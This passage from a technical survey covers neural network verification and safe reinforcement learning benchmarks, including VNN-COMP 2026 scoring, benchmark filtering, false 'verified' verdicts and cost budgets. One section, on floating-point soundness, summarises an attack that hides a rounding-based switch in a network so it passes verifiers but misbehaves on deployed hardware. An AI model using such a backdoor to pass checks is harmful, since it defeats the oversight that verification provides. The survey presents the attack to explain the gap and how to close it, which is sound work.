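The outer probability is over the draw of the N samples. For q to exceed ε, all N samples must miss a set of failures with total probability ε, and the chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ.

Scenario optimisation reaches this result by treating δ as the solution of an optimisation problem with one constraint per sample. Conformal prediction reaches it by ranking the new state's score among the sampled ones. Both also allow the user to ignore the k highest-scoring failures, which accepts more states. The requirement then becomes

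Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N.

A proof by reachability analysis instead shows that the system doesn't fail from any initial state x in X₀. This guarantee doesn't involve ε, β or a distribution.

Sampling is attractive because the number of simulations required does not depend on the number of state variables. With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, it takes 13,809 simulations for either a pendulum or a quadrotor. Each quadrotor simulation takes somewhat longer, but the total computing time does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

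In high dimensions, the small share of starting states on which ε permits failure can span a wide region, as can the sets excluded around the goal. If a quadrotor's starting states are spread evenly over a 12-dimensional box, a smaller box of the same shape with 0.1 percent of the volume is 56 percent as wide. With ε = 0.1 percent, the controller could fail throughout that smaller box and still meet the guarantee.

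The number of simulations needed, N, grows in proportion to 1/ε. At ε = 0.001, a machine that starts 1,000 times a day could fail once a day on average. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion starts would take about 14 billion simulations. A guarantee for q can also look better than it is if the method rejects most states. When it accepts only a tenth of them, the failure rate among the accepted states can be as high as 10ε.

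The choice of P matters just as much. If the machine's real starting states follow a different distribution, whose density is at most c times that of P, the probability bound rises from ε to cε. Suppose the real states are again spread evenly, but only over the middle half of each variable's range. With two variables, c is 4, and the bound for ε = 0.001 is only 0.4 percent. With 12 variables, c is 4,096, and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

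## Time limits, task selection and scoring in verification competitions

A guarantee from sampled starting states depends on the distribution researchers sample from. Competition results likewise depend on the choice of problems, which are not a random sample of the networks engineers want to verify. Researchers propose the problems, filter them and decide how long each tool may run. VNN-COMP, the mostly open-loop contest, publishes enough detail to show how these decisions affect the scores.

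### How verdicts become a score

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. Each earned 10 points for a correct "verified" or "falsified" and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled each tool's points to those of the best tool on the same benchmark:

benchmark score = 100 × (points the tool earned) / (most points any tool earned)

Negative scores counted as zero. The total reported by Ladner and colleagues is the sum of scores on the 24 main-track benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points, so the maximum was 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.

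Because of the scaling, a score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University selected the 60 image-classification problems in one benchmark to include many difficult ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them and scored 100. It also scored 100 on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where it solved every problem, and on a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where it found 36 counterexamples in 45 instances and proved no properties.

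A tool can also lose points because of another tool's result. On ViT, a benchmark of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 instances and would have scored 100, but another entrant, ACT, answered "verified" on all 200, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5.

All benchmarks have equal weight, whatever their size. The certificate benchmark cersyve has 12 instances and the text-classifier benchmark safeNLP has 1,080, so one correct answer on cersyve counts as much as 90 on safeNLP.

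The penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing unless the guess is very likely to be right. A guess with probability p of being right gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 93.75 percent. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs and answers "verified" when its search suggests that no counterexample exists. Its developer says these answers aren't sound. On LinearizeNN, where 59 of the 60 properties are true, SobolBox answered everything correctly and scored 100, as did eight other tools. On cGAN it got 19 answers right and two wrong, which left it with −110 points and a score of zero.

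The entrants also help choose the problems. A benchmark goes into the main track if at least half of them vote for it, and into a separately scored extended track if it gets at least one vote. Developers have a reason to vote for problems their tool can handle, though the vote kept out only six of the 30 benchmarks in 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report a smaller main track of 16 benchmarks the year before, with nine in the extended track. The highest possible total was therefore 1,600, and totals from the two years aren't comparable. They also tried a different scoring scheme, which swapped the tools in fifth and sixth place.

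### Saturation on the control benchmarks

The person who proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the limits are supposed to total no more than six hours, though two benchmarks totaled 11.5 and 15 hours. The limit for ACAS Xu is 116 seconds because six hours is divided among 186 instances. This limit is unrelated to the use of the network in aircraft, since a manufacturer would need to verify it only once, before installing it, and could wait for days.

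The table gives results on four benchmarks related to control. In LinearizeNN, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, which another network generates from the aircraft's position and heading. The last column gives results for SuperSimple, a tool that Kaulen deliberately kept basic.

| Benchmark | True and false properties | Average time limit | Tools that solved everything | Next best result | SuperSimple: proofs and counterexamples |
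|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 and 47 | 116 s | 3 | 184 of 186 | 54 and 38 |
| cersyve | 6 and 6 | About 90 s | 3 | 11 of 12 | 0 and 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 68 and 12 | Under 30 s | 2 | 9 of 80 | 0 and 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 59 and 1 | 15 min | 9, including SobolBox | 54 of 60 | 14 and 1 |

The best tools now solve every instance in all four benchmarks. For ACAS Xu this reflects real progress. Runs once took days, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each took 13 seconds on one of the hardest instances. Nine of the 13 tools solved at least 95 percent of the instances, so the result does not depend on one exceptional program.

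Once a tool solves every instance in a benchmark, though, its score can't reflect further improvement. VNN-COMP gives no bonus for speed, so a tool that became ten times faster on ACAS Xu would still score 100. The score also doesn't show how much larger a network or input set the tool could have handled.

As in the reachability competition, refuted properties count as solved. In the extended track, four tools scored 100 on one benchmark by refuting all 50 instances. Judging by its name, the benchmark tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output only moves in one direction as an input grows. Even a proof may have little to do with safety. In LinearizeNN, the tools check that the steering network stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear controller, which doesn't show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

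On LSNC-ReLU, the benchmark on Lyapunov stability, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. The other 11 entrants proved none of the 68 true properties, though NNV found nine of the 12 counterexamples and PyRAT found eight. Five of the 11 don't list LSNC-ReLU among the benchmarks they entered, so their lack of proofs isn't evidence that their methods fail on it.

Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. The verifier searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN on the whole input set, and stops if the bounds are too loose. It never splits a problem into smaller pieces, and it ran without a graphics processor. It still solved 149 of the 150 instances in MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, one fewer than the winner, so that benchmark can hardly distinguish an advanced verifier from a basic one.

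Among the control benchmarks, SuperSimple proved fewer than half of the true ACAS Xu properties, a quarter of those in LinearizeNN and none in cersyve or LSNC-ReLU. These problems therefore still seem to require branch and bound, and they remain a useful test for a new tool even though they no longer distinguish the best tools from one another.

Harder control problems exist, but they take too long to verify in a competition. The two-stage method's proof for cartpole took 21 hours, while the contest allows six hours for a whole benchmark. LSNC-ReLU fits because it uses a simplified quadrotor and each instance is small enough to solve in under half a minute. The control benchmarks are therefore saturated partly because the organisers can only include problems that fit the time limit.

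### How proposers filter the instances

Competitions have limited computer time, so it makes sense to use it on problems where the tools are likely to differ. Several proposers therefore remove problems that are too easy. This makes for a better contest, but the percentage solved then covers only the harder problems that remain.

The ViT benchmark tests whether a tiny change to the pixels of a photograph could alter a network's answer. The α,β-CROWN team started from ordinary test photographs and dropped every image for which a gradient attack, restarted 1,000 times, found such a change. They also dropped the images that a simple bound could easily verify, then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each of two networks. α,β-CROWN's 61.5 percent is therefore its success rate on images that neither quick method settled. If the quick methods had settled 90 percent of the original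 images, for example, α,β-CROWN would have left less than 4 percent of the original images undecided.

The team acknowledges that filtering out counterexamples makes the benchmark a poor test of whether a tool is sound. No entrant found a counterexample to any of the 200 instances, so a program that printed "verified" every time would have scored 100.

The networks in the power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, predict how to run an electricity grid, and the tools check whether a prediction could break a physical limit, such as the capacity of a transmission line, by more than a threshold. The proposers chose the thresholds and the range of inputs by testing whether a simple attack easily found a violation. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties. A grid operator would set the threshold according to what the equipment can tolerate, so this result doesn't mean that 62 of 69 predictions would be acceptable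 to one.

Kaulen's benchmark makes it possible to measure the effect of selection. He started from the long α,β-CROWN run mentioned earlier, which covered 10,000 test images for each of six networks, and sorted the images by how long they took. For each network he then drew

- two images that took up to 10 seconds;
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds;
- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds;
- three that were still undecided at 1,000 seconds.

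Images that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide make up 30 percent of the resulting benchmark, compared with 5 percent of all the images. The tool decided 95 percent of the full set and 63 percent of the benchmark. The time limits also differ, averaging 360 seconds in the competition, but most of the gap between these rates must come from the selection of harder images. Selecting by α,β-CROWN's running time also puts that tool at a disadvantage, because a problem that is hard for one verifier may be easier for another.

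Unfiltered problems can mislead in a different way if readers take "solved" to mean "proved". In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) sampled 100 images for each of 25 ReLU networks that classify small photographs, and tested whether changing each pixel by up to 1.2 percent of its range could change the classification. At least one of three tools solved 2,364 of the 2,500 instances (95 percent), but the tools proved robustness for only 102 (4 percent).

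### Timeouts as missing data

In Kaulen's full run, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 images undecided after 1,000 seconds. The undecided share ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 percent, depending on the network. Each of these images has a definite but unknown answer, so researchers have to decide how to count it when they report a success rate.

Two of the six networks show how much this decision can matter. They have the same basic design and task, but one has wider layers. The tool proved 66.0 percent of the images robust for the narrower network and left 6.6 percent undecided. For the wider one, it proved 60.3 percent robust and left 14.3 percent undecided.

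| Treatment of timeouts | Narrower network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Drop them | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Count them as successes | 72.6% | 74.6% |

The narrower network looks clearly better in the first row, the two are about equal in the second, and the wider one is ahead in the third. Counting timeouts as failures is the right choice for a safety claim, because it gives no credit without a proof. But the score then depends on both the network and the verifier, so these results don't settle which network is more robust.

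The undecided images probably don't resemble the decided ones, so dropping the timeouts could skew the results. On Kaulen's benchmark in the competition, α,β-CROWN found most of its counterexamples in less than 30 seconds each, while one of its proofs took 481 seconds. An image that is still undecided after a long search is therefore more likely than average to be robust. However, Vibecheck found a counterexample in about four seconds on one instance that α,β-CROWN left undecided.

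A longer limit would settle some of these cases but take a lot of computer time. The 2,994 timeouts alone used almost 35 days of running time, and doubling the limit could add up to 35 more.

Time limits can also change how tools compare. NNV solved 95 percent of ACAS Xu instances within 116 seconds. Nearly all of its proofs took at least 17 seconds, so with a 15-second limit and the same settings it would have solved only about 25 percent, mostly by finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN would have lost little or nothing. Someone who saw only the 15-second results might conclude that NNV can't prove these properties.

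A timeout can matter more for controllers than for images. A proof about one photograph doesn't depend on proofs about the others. But if a tool divides a stability proof into 80 rings of states, one undecided ring makes the whole proof fail, since the system might get stuck there. The controller would then remain unverified even if the tool had proved 99 percent of the pieces.

### Who proposes the benchmarks

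The α,β-CROWN team won in both 2025 and 2026, and it proposed at least seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026, including LSNC-ReLU and ViT. This raises the suspicion that it did well because it had designed part of the test.

The scores give some support to this. On its own team's seven benchmarks, α,β-CROWN led PyRAT, which came third overall, by an average of 38 points, compared with 16 on the other 17. But the seven may be harder, and α,β-CROWN would have won without them. It scored 100 on each of the other 17, so it lost points in that year's main track only on benchmarks its own team had proposed.

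Vibecheck is better evidence against the suspicion. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second with 2,279 points, 97 percent of the winner's total, and solved 3,108 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. On the seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team, Vibecheck scored 646 points and α,β-CROWN scored 644. Solving these problems evidently doesn't require α,β-CROWN or the years of work behind it.

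The benchmarks may still favour one approach. Vibecheck combines several published techniques, including branch and bound on a graphics processor and the kind of slope optimisation that α-CROWN introduced. Its success shows that other people can now reproduce the leading method quickly, but not that the benchmarks treat all methods equally. Bak also knew the contest well, having co-authored the competition report and proposed three of the benchmarks. And a contest with public networks and a clear score suits a coding agent, which can run each new version of its program and see at once whether the results have improved. It is still unclear whether Vibecheck would do as well on networks from outside the contest.

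Most entrants adapt their tools to the contest to some degree. In 2025, entrants had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test sets, according to Kaulen and colleagues. This rule prevents tuning to individual instances, but developers can still prepare for a known network and a known type of specification. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say they do no tuning. NeuralSAT came fourth in 2026. Ladner and colleagues include less tuning among their ideas for future contests.

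An engineer with a new controller, by contrast, would typically run a tool with its default settings. König tested eight verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, using about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-processor time. The study was partly a response to research papers, which often test a method on a few benchmarks created for that purpose and compare it with baselines chosen for no stated reason. As a result, researchers have called several methods the state of the art without anyone comparing them directly.

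König also found that the tools solve very different instances, which a ranking doesn't show. Of 2,500 instances with networks that classify handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of five CPU-based tools, but only 42 were solved by all five. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both had competitive results on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other couldn't. If one verifier returns "unknown" on a controller, it is therefore worth trying another, even one that ranks lower.

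## Whether a "verified" verdict is itself correct

A verifier that returns "unknown" wastes computer time, but one that wrongly returns "verified" can lead an engineer to install an unsafe controller. This second error is hard to catch because a "verified" verdict usually comes with no evidence, so the only way to check it is to repeat the proof with another program. A "falsified" verdict is easier to check because it comes with an input that anyone can feed to the network, usually in a fraction of a second.

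### How a competition catches wrong answers

VNN-COMP's organisers usually don't know the right answers. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation. They run the network on its counterexample, and if this confirms the violation, every tool that answered "verified" is penalised for a wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues applied the same rule in 2025. A tool that wrongly answers "verified" therefore loses points only if another entrant finds a counterexample, and otherwise earns the same points as it would for a correct proof.

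The penalty counts don't show how often tools wrongly reported "verified", because an invalid or missing counterexample draws the same penalty. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties in the 2026 main track, and its developer blames at least some of them on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Anyone can detect a corrupted counterexample by running the network on it. ACT's three penalties on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks must also be for bad counterexamples, because other tools proved all three properties true.

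### SobolBox and ACT

SobolBox's "verified" answers rest on sampling rather than proof. It starts from sampled points, uses optimisation to find the highest and lowest outputs it can, and checks whether these extremes satisfy the property. The range it finds lies inside the true range, but a proof needs a range that encloses the true one.

A one-input network shows what can go wrong. Let

f(x) = ReLU(1 − 1000·|x − c|)

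for some number c between −1 and 1. (ReLUs can compute the absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).) The output is zero except within 0.001 of c, where it rises to 1. Samples spaced 0.004 apart can all miss this spike, and the function is flat everywhere else, so an optimiser gets no hint of where to look. The search would then support the false claim that f stays below 0.5.

Besides LinearizeNN, SobolBox also matched the sound tools on TLLVerifyBench, a set of randomly generated networks with two inputs, where it scored 100. Across the main track, the organisers accepted 204 "verified" verdicts from SobolBox. At least 194 of them were correct, because they come from LinearizeNN, TLLVerifyBench and ACAS Xu, where other tools proved every true property.

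SobolBox is usually right on these problems, but the evidence that its verdicts are correct comes from the other tools. If an engineer ran only SobolBox on a new controller, "verified" would mean only that a good search had found nothing wrong. NNV and n2v also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results tables combine verdicts based on every kind of evidence in a single "verified" column.

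It isn't clear whether ACT's claimed proofs are correct. On the image benchmark ViT, ACT claimed 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN claimed 123, so up to 77 of ACT's proofs were claimed by no other tool. Each valid counterexample to an ACT proof would have turned a gain of 10 points into a loss of 150, so five would have put ACT behind α,β-CROWN on this benchmark. Nobody found one, but the filtering of the images had already made that unlikely.

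There are reasons to doubt the 77. ACT took between about 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on each instance, while α,β-CROWN needed over a minute for some of those it solved. A tool that splits hard problems into smaller ones would normally take longer on the hard ones. ACT was also much weaker on other image classifiers, proving 35 properties in the CIFAR-100 benchmark while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, ACT gave wrong answers on seven of the eight false properties. If those answers were "verified", which the totals don't show, ACT called 71 of the 72 properties true.

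ACT might, however, have a better way of bounding attention layers, which ViT's networks contain and most of the other benchmarks lack. ACT's developers also describe a safeguard that compares sampled runs of the network with the computed bounds. If a neuron's actual value falls outside its bounds, the verifier has a bug. The 77 properties may well all be true, but until someone checks them, it seems best to treat them as undecided.

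### Opposite verdicts without a penalty

The extended track included a benchmark on nonlinear adaptive cruise control, with 50 instances and one network. No tool received a penalty on it.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 19 |

These verdicts can't all be right. α,β-CROWN verified 34 of the 50 instances, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each falsified 17. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one instance must have received both verdicts. Under the burden-of-proof rule, α,β-CROWN should have lost 150 points for verifying an instance with a valid counterexample.

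The likely explanation is a rule about numerical tolerance. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only approximately, which could change the problem. Suppose the network outputs its input, x ranges from 0 to 1, and the output must not exceed 1. The property is true, but a check that allows x = 1.00005 would accept that value as a counterexample. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy its constraints exactly.

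The organisers still allow an error of up to 0.0001 in the output, because two correct programs can compute slightly different values for the same input. A counterexample that needs this allowance earns full points, but it doesn't count against tools that answered "verified". For example, suppose the output must stay below 5, and one tool submits as a counterexample an input for which the organisers' program computes 4.99995. That tool gets 10 points, and so does a tool that proved the output stays below 5.

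The published rules let opposite verdicts both earn points only in this way, so this probably explains the cruise-control result. But Ladner and colleagues list individual instances only for the main track, and a scoring error would produce the same totals. The benchmark also exists only in a new specification format, which two tools might have interpreted differently.

If tolerance is the explanation, neither tool has to be badly wrong, since the network's output comes within 0.0001 of the limit. Whether it falls just inside or just outside would hardly matter for a real car. A proof that the output stays at least some meaningful distance from the limit would be more useful.

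### Planted counterexamples

The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, a set of 60 instances on two networks, to expose false proofs. In some instances, the team planted counterexamples that an ordinary gradient search is unlikely to find, so it knows the properties in those instances are false even if no tool can refute them. A tool that treats a failed search as a proof, or that computes wrong bounds, could return "verified" on these instances.

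| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties are on instances that α,β-CROWN falsified. They seem to be for false proofs, although invalid counterexamples would have drawn the same penalty. α,β-CROWN's penalty was almost certainly for a counterexample that failed the check rather than a false proof. No tool found a valid counterexample to that instance, so an answer of "verified" would not have been penalized.

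CORA found none of the counterexamples, but it didn't report the false properties as true, which is the correct behavior for a sound verifier when its search fails.

Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples for NeuralSAT's eight instances, and for two of those instances only α,β-CROWN found one. If NeuralSAT did answer "verified" on all eight, and those two tools hadn't entered, the organisers would have accepted all its answers and it would have won the benchmark. The designers' knowledge of the correct answers wouldn't have prevented this, because the scoring didn't use it. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers in future contests.

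A clean result on SoundnessBench is limited evidence of soundness. The 14 true properties are easy, and CORA proved each in about a second. The networks contain only linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs, so they can't reveal a mistake in how a tool handles attention layers or a plant's sines and cosines. Neither ACT nor SobolBox entered this benchmark, although their "verified" verdicts most need such a test. The α,β-CROWN team's description of ViT mentions earlier work on soundness tests for that type of network, so it should be possible to test ACT on similar problems with planted counterexamples.

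### Proofs about a different program

Even a correct proof about exact real numbers may not apply to the program that runs on the machine, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the order of operations can then matter as much as the precision. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, and rounds it to 2²⁴. As a result:

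- (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
- (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

In double precision, both orders give 1. A neuron computes a sum, so the same rounding error can occur inside a network. Suppose an output consists of this sum and has to be at least 0.5. The exact value is 1, so a verifier can correctly prove the property for exact arithmetic. If the deployed program adds the numbers in the first order in single precision, it outputs 0 and violates the property.

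Researchers had attacked verifiers through rounding before. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the optimisation program that the verifier relied on. Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited the difference between the verified network and the deployed one, but their attack works only if the two use different numerical precision.

The 2025 attack also works when the verifier and the target machine use the same precision. An attacker can use a sum that equals 1 in one environment and 0 in another as a switch, and connect it to the rest of the network. The network then behaves well in the verifier's calculation and badly on the target machine, for example by swapping its two classes for most inputs. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed such backdoors. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because its proof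 would still be about the real-number network rather than the network as the target machine computes it.

For an ordinary controller from a trusted source, the gap is probably much smaller. A standard result in numerical analysis says that adding n numbers, in any order, gives an error of at most about

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, in single precision. Each neuron in the pendulum controller's second hidden layer adds 25 products. If none of them is larger than 1, the error in that sum is at most about 0.00004. For the sum with 2²⁴ in it, the same formula allows an error of about 4. So the danger lies mainly in very large numbers that cancel, which an engineer can look for. Later layers can magnify a small error, and the closed loop repeats it at every step, but a strongly stabilising controller also shrinks earlier errors. Rounding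 then matters mostly when the proof has almost no margin.

Translating the network and the property into files can create a similar gap. Tools read the network from a file in the ONNX format, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this format has no formal definition of what its operations mean. Its documentation explains convolution in one sentence and refers readers to other software for details of several other operations. The original specification format, VNN-LIB, had no formally defined syntax, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different files. Users also had to write the conditions for a counterexample instead of the property they wanted to prove. If they reversed an inequality by mistake, a sound tool could prove the wrong statement.

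VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. Every main-track benchmark was available in that format that year, although tools could still use the old version.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for a false "verified" is to have the verifier output its proof. For a method based on linear bounds and splitting, the proof would list every input box and the slopes used to bound the network on it. A separate program could check that the boxes cover the whole input set and that each bound follows from its slopes. This checker wouldn't have to search for good slopes or decide where to split, so it could be short enough for people to inspect, and it could use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

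The work of checking a proof depends mainly on the number of boxes. The proof that ReLU(x) − x is never negative needs one box, but the cartpole barrier function that Vertovec and colleagues verified took more than three million regions, and a checker would have to go through all of them. Arithmetic with exact fractions is also slow, because their numerators and denominators can grow with every operation, so checking could take longer than finding the proof did on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. If proofs had been mandatory in 2026, the organisers could have settled the dispute over ACT without anyone finding a counterexample.

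A checked proof would still concern the network in the file. To cover rounding as well, a tool can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which protects against rounding errors in the verifier. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of floating-point soundness. In 2025 they claimed it without qualification, and PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 they claimed it only for CPU calculations, and PyRAT ran on a machine that also had a GPU. According to its description, PyRAT uses the GPU for larger networks, so some of its 2026 verdicts may lack the guarantee.

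Szász and colleagues show that bounds rounded this way can also cover the deployed program, if the tool is given the program's precision and order of addition. For a network as small as the pendulum's controller, an engineer could easily fix the order and run the network on a simple processor. This is much harder on a graphics processor, which adds many numbers in parallel and may change the order from one run to the next. There are about 10³⁰ ways to group a sum of 25 numbers, so a tool can't try them all. It could use the general error formula instead, but the looser bounds might change a "verified" verdict to "unknown".

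In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't affect the result unless a sum overflows, meaning it exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Each number is stored as a whole-number multiple of a fixed small unit, so addition is exact. Multiplication still rounds, but the error has a known maximum. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to proofs that hold for deployed networks. An engineer would have to convert the network, check that it still performs well, rule out overflow and verify the converted version.

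Testing the deployed program takes less work and can catch mistakes that none of these methods address, such as a wrong file or a faulty conversion. The competition checks counterexamples with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks, but a controller may use different software. Engineers can run both programs on the same inputs, compare the outputs, and search for counterexamples on the deployed one. For example, if the two versions of the pendulum's controller never differed by more than 0.001 in torque in these tests, engineers could add a disturbance of up to 0.01 to the torque in the model and repeat the proof. The tests would cover only a sample of inputs, so a rare difference above 0.01 could still invalidate the result.

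## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks measure

Safe reinforcement learning (RL) benchmarks measure average reward and cost over simulated episodes. They do not establish whether a controller is safe, so readers have to judge what the averages imply about safety.

At every time step, the simulator returns two numbers, a reward r and a cost c. The cost is zero while the robot behaves acceptably and positive when it does something unsafe, such as touching an obstacle. Training looks for the policy that solves

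maximise E[Σ rₜ]  subject to  E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

The sums run over one episode, E is the average over episodes, and d is the cost budget. (Theoretical versions give later steps less weight, but the scores discussed here are plain totals.)

A benchmark's test can be weaker than its stated constraint. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of tasks, states a constraint that must hold from every starting state. But it counts a policy as safe if the average cost over 128 test episodes is below the limit d, so low costs from some starting states can offset costs above d from others.

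### What a budget of 25 permits

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this constrained problem as the field's standard and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) described Safety Gym as among the most popular public benchmarks for safe RL, and by then it had a variant with more robots, Bullet Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the original and is now the most widely used for robot control.

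In the Goal task, a robot drives to a target while avoiding hazards. In Push it moves a block to the target, in Circle it laps a circle without crossing a boundary, and in Velocity it runs forward under a speed limit. Most of the robots are simple, even though they have many inputs. CRAX borrows several of these tasks, and its Point robot has 62 inputs but only three degrees of freedom, so its input dimension isn't comparable to the 12 state variables of a quadrotor.

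The usual budget for average cost per episode is d = 25. In Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne task, a race car drives for 1,000 steps of 0.04 seconds each, and each step in contact with a barrier adds 1 to the cost. A policy can average 25 steps of contact per episode, or one second in every 40, and still meet the budget. Bullet Safety Gym's car task has 500 steps, so the same budget allows contact 5 percent of the time. CRAX also uses d = 25, for episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps, but in some of its hazard zones the cost per step rises as the robot gets closer to the centre.

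Because the budget limits an average, it also allows 39 perfect episodes followed by one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe.

Many algorithms push the average cost toward the budget, d. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline, subtracts the cost from the reward with a penalty weight that rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below. On CRAX's easiest Goal task, five of the seven constrained methods finished with costs between 24.8 and 25.2. One of them, FOCOPS, earned the highest reward, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 made it unsafe under the benchmark's rule. PPO-Lagrangian won the task with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The confidence intervals on this task are around 5 percent, so the 0.2 difference in cost between the two methods is well within the noise.

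In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive budget makes sense for battery use or wear, but not for events such as hitting a person. When they gave several existing algorithms a budget of 15 instead of zero, the algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward there.

### Average cost, frequency and severity

In papers on safe RL, "safer" can mean at least four things: a lower average cost, fewer episodes with any violation, a less severe worst violation, or fewer violations during training. These measures can rank the same controllers differently. Suppose two warehouse robots run 1,000-step episodes, with a cost of 1 for each step in contact with something. The first is in contact for 10 steps in every episode, and the second for 500 steps in one episode out of 100. The second robot has a lower average cost (5 rather than 10) and fewer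 episodes with a violation, but its worst episode has 50 times as much contact.

Two hypothetical robots each train for 10,000 episodes and finish with the same average cost of 20 per episode, where each step of contact adds 1. Robot A brushes against a shelf at 0.1 metres per second for 20 steps in every episode. Robot B touches nothing in 49 episodes out of 50, but in the other it hits a person at 2 metres per second on the first step and keeps pushing until the end. Robot A starts from a cautious controller and has a cost of 20 throughout training, while Robot B starts from scratch and averages 300 for the first half and 20 for the second.

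| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes with a violation | 100% | 2% |
| Highest cost in one episode | 20 | 1,000 |
| Fastest collision | 0.1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Unsafe steps during training | 200,000 | 1.6 million |

Robots A and B both meet the budget with the same score. B is better if violations should be rare, and A is better if they should be mild. The cost signal doesn't include collision speed, so no statistic computed from it could be used to compare the robots on that measure.

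Average cost limits how often violations happen only when it is very low. If every violation adds at least 1 to the cost, the probability of a violation in an episode can't exceed the average cost. A policy that meets a budget of 0.01 would therefore have violations in at most 1 percent of episodes. A budget of 25 allows violations in every episode, and nearly a quarter of episodes could have a cost above 100.

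A high share of clean episodes, however, does not limit the average cost. If 2 percent of episodes go wrong, making those episodes worse can raise the average cost without limit while the share of clean episodes stays at 98 percent. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for a survival measure in which each unit of cost may end the run. The survival probability can stay the same while the expected cost grows without bound.

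Published results also show that average cost can give a different picture of safety from the results of individual episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, report both the average cost and the share of episodes over budget. One of their methods had an average cost of 22.6 on the hardest FormulaOne level, which is within the budget, but 16 percent of its episodes had costs above 25 and 7.3 percent had costs above 100. In Wagner and colleagues' tests on a swimming robot, two algorithms had average costs of 6.5 and 6.3, but 57 percent of episodes were clean for one and 33 percent for the other.

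### Low cost from doing little

A robot that doesn't move rarely hits anything, so a cost is hard to interpret without the reward. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this well because they aimed for zero cost. At each training update, their method, SB-TRPO, estimates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve. The update must achieve at least three quarters of that reduction, and within that requirement the method tries to raise the reward. The table compares it with CPO, an older method that puts cost reduction first whenever the policy breaks the constraint.

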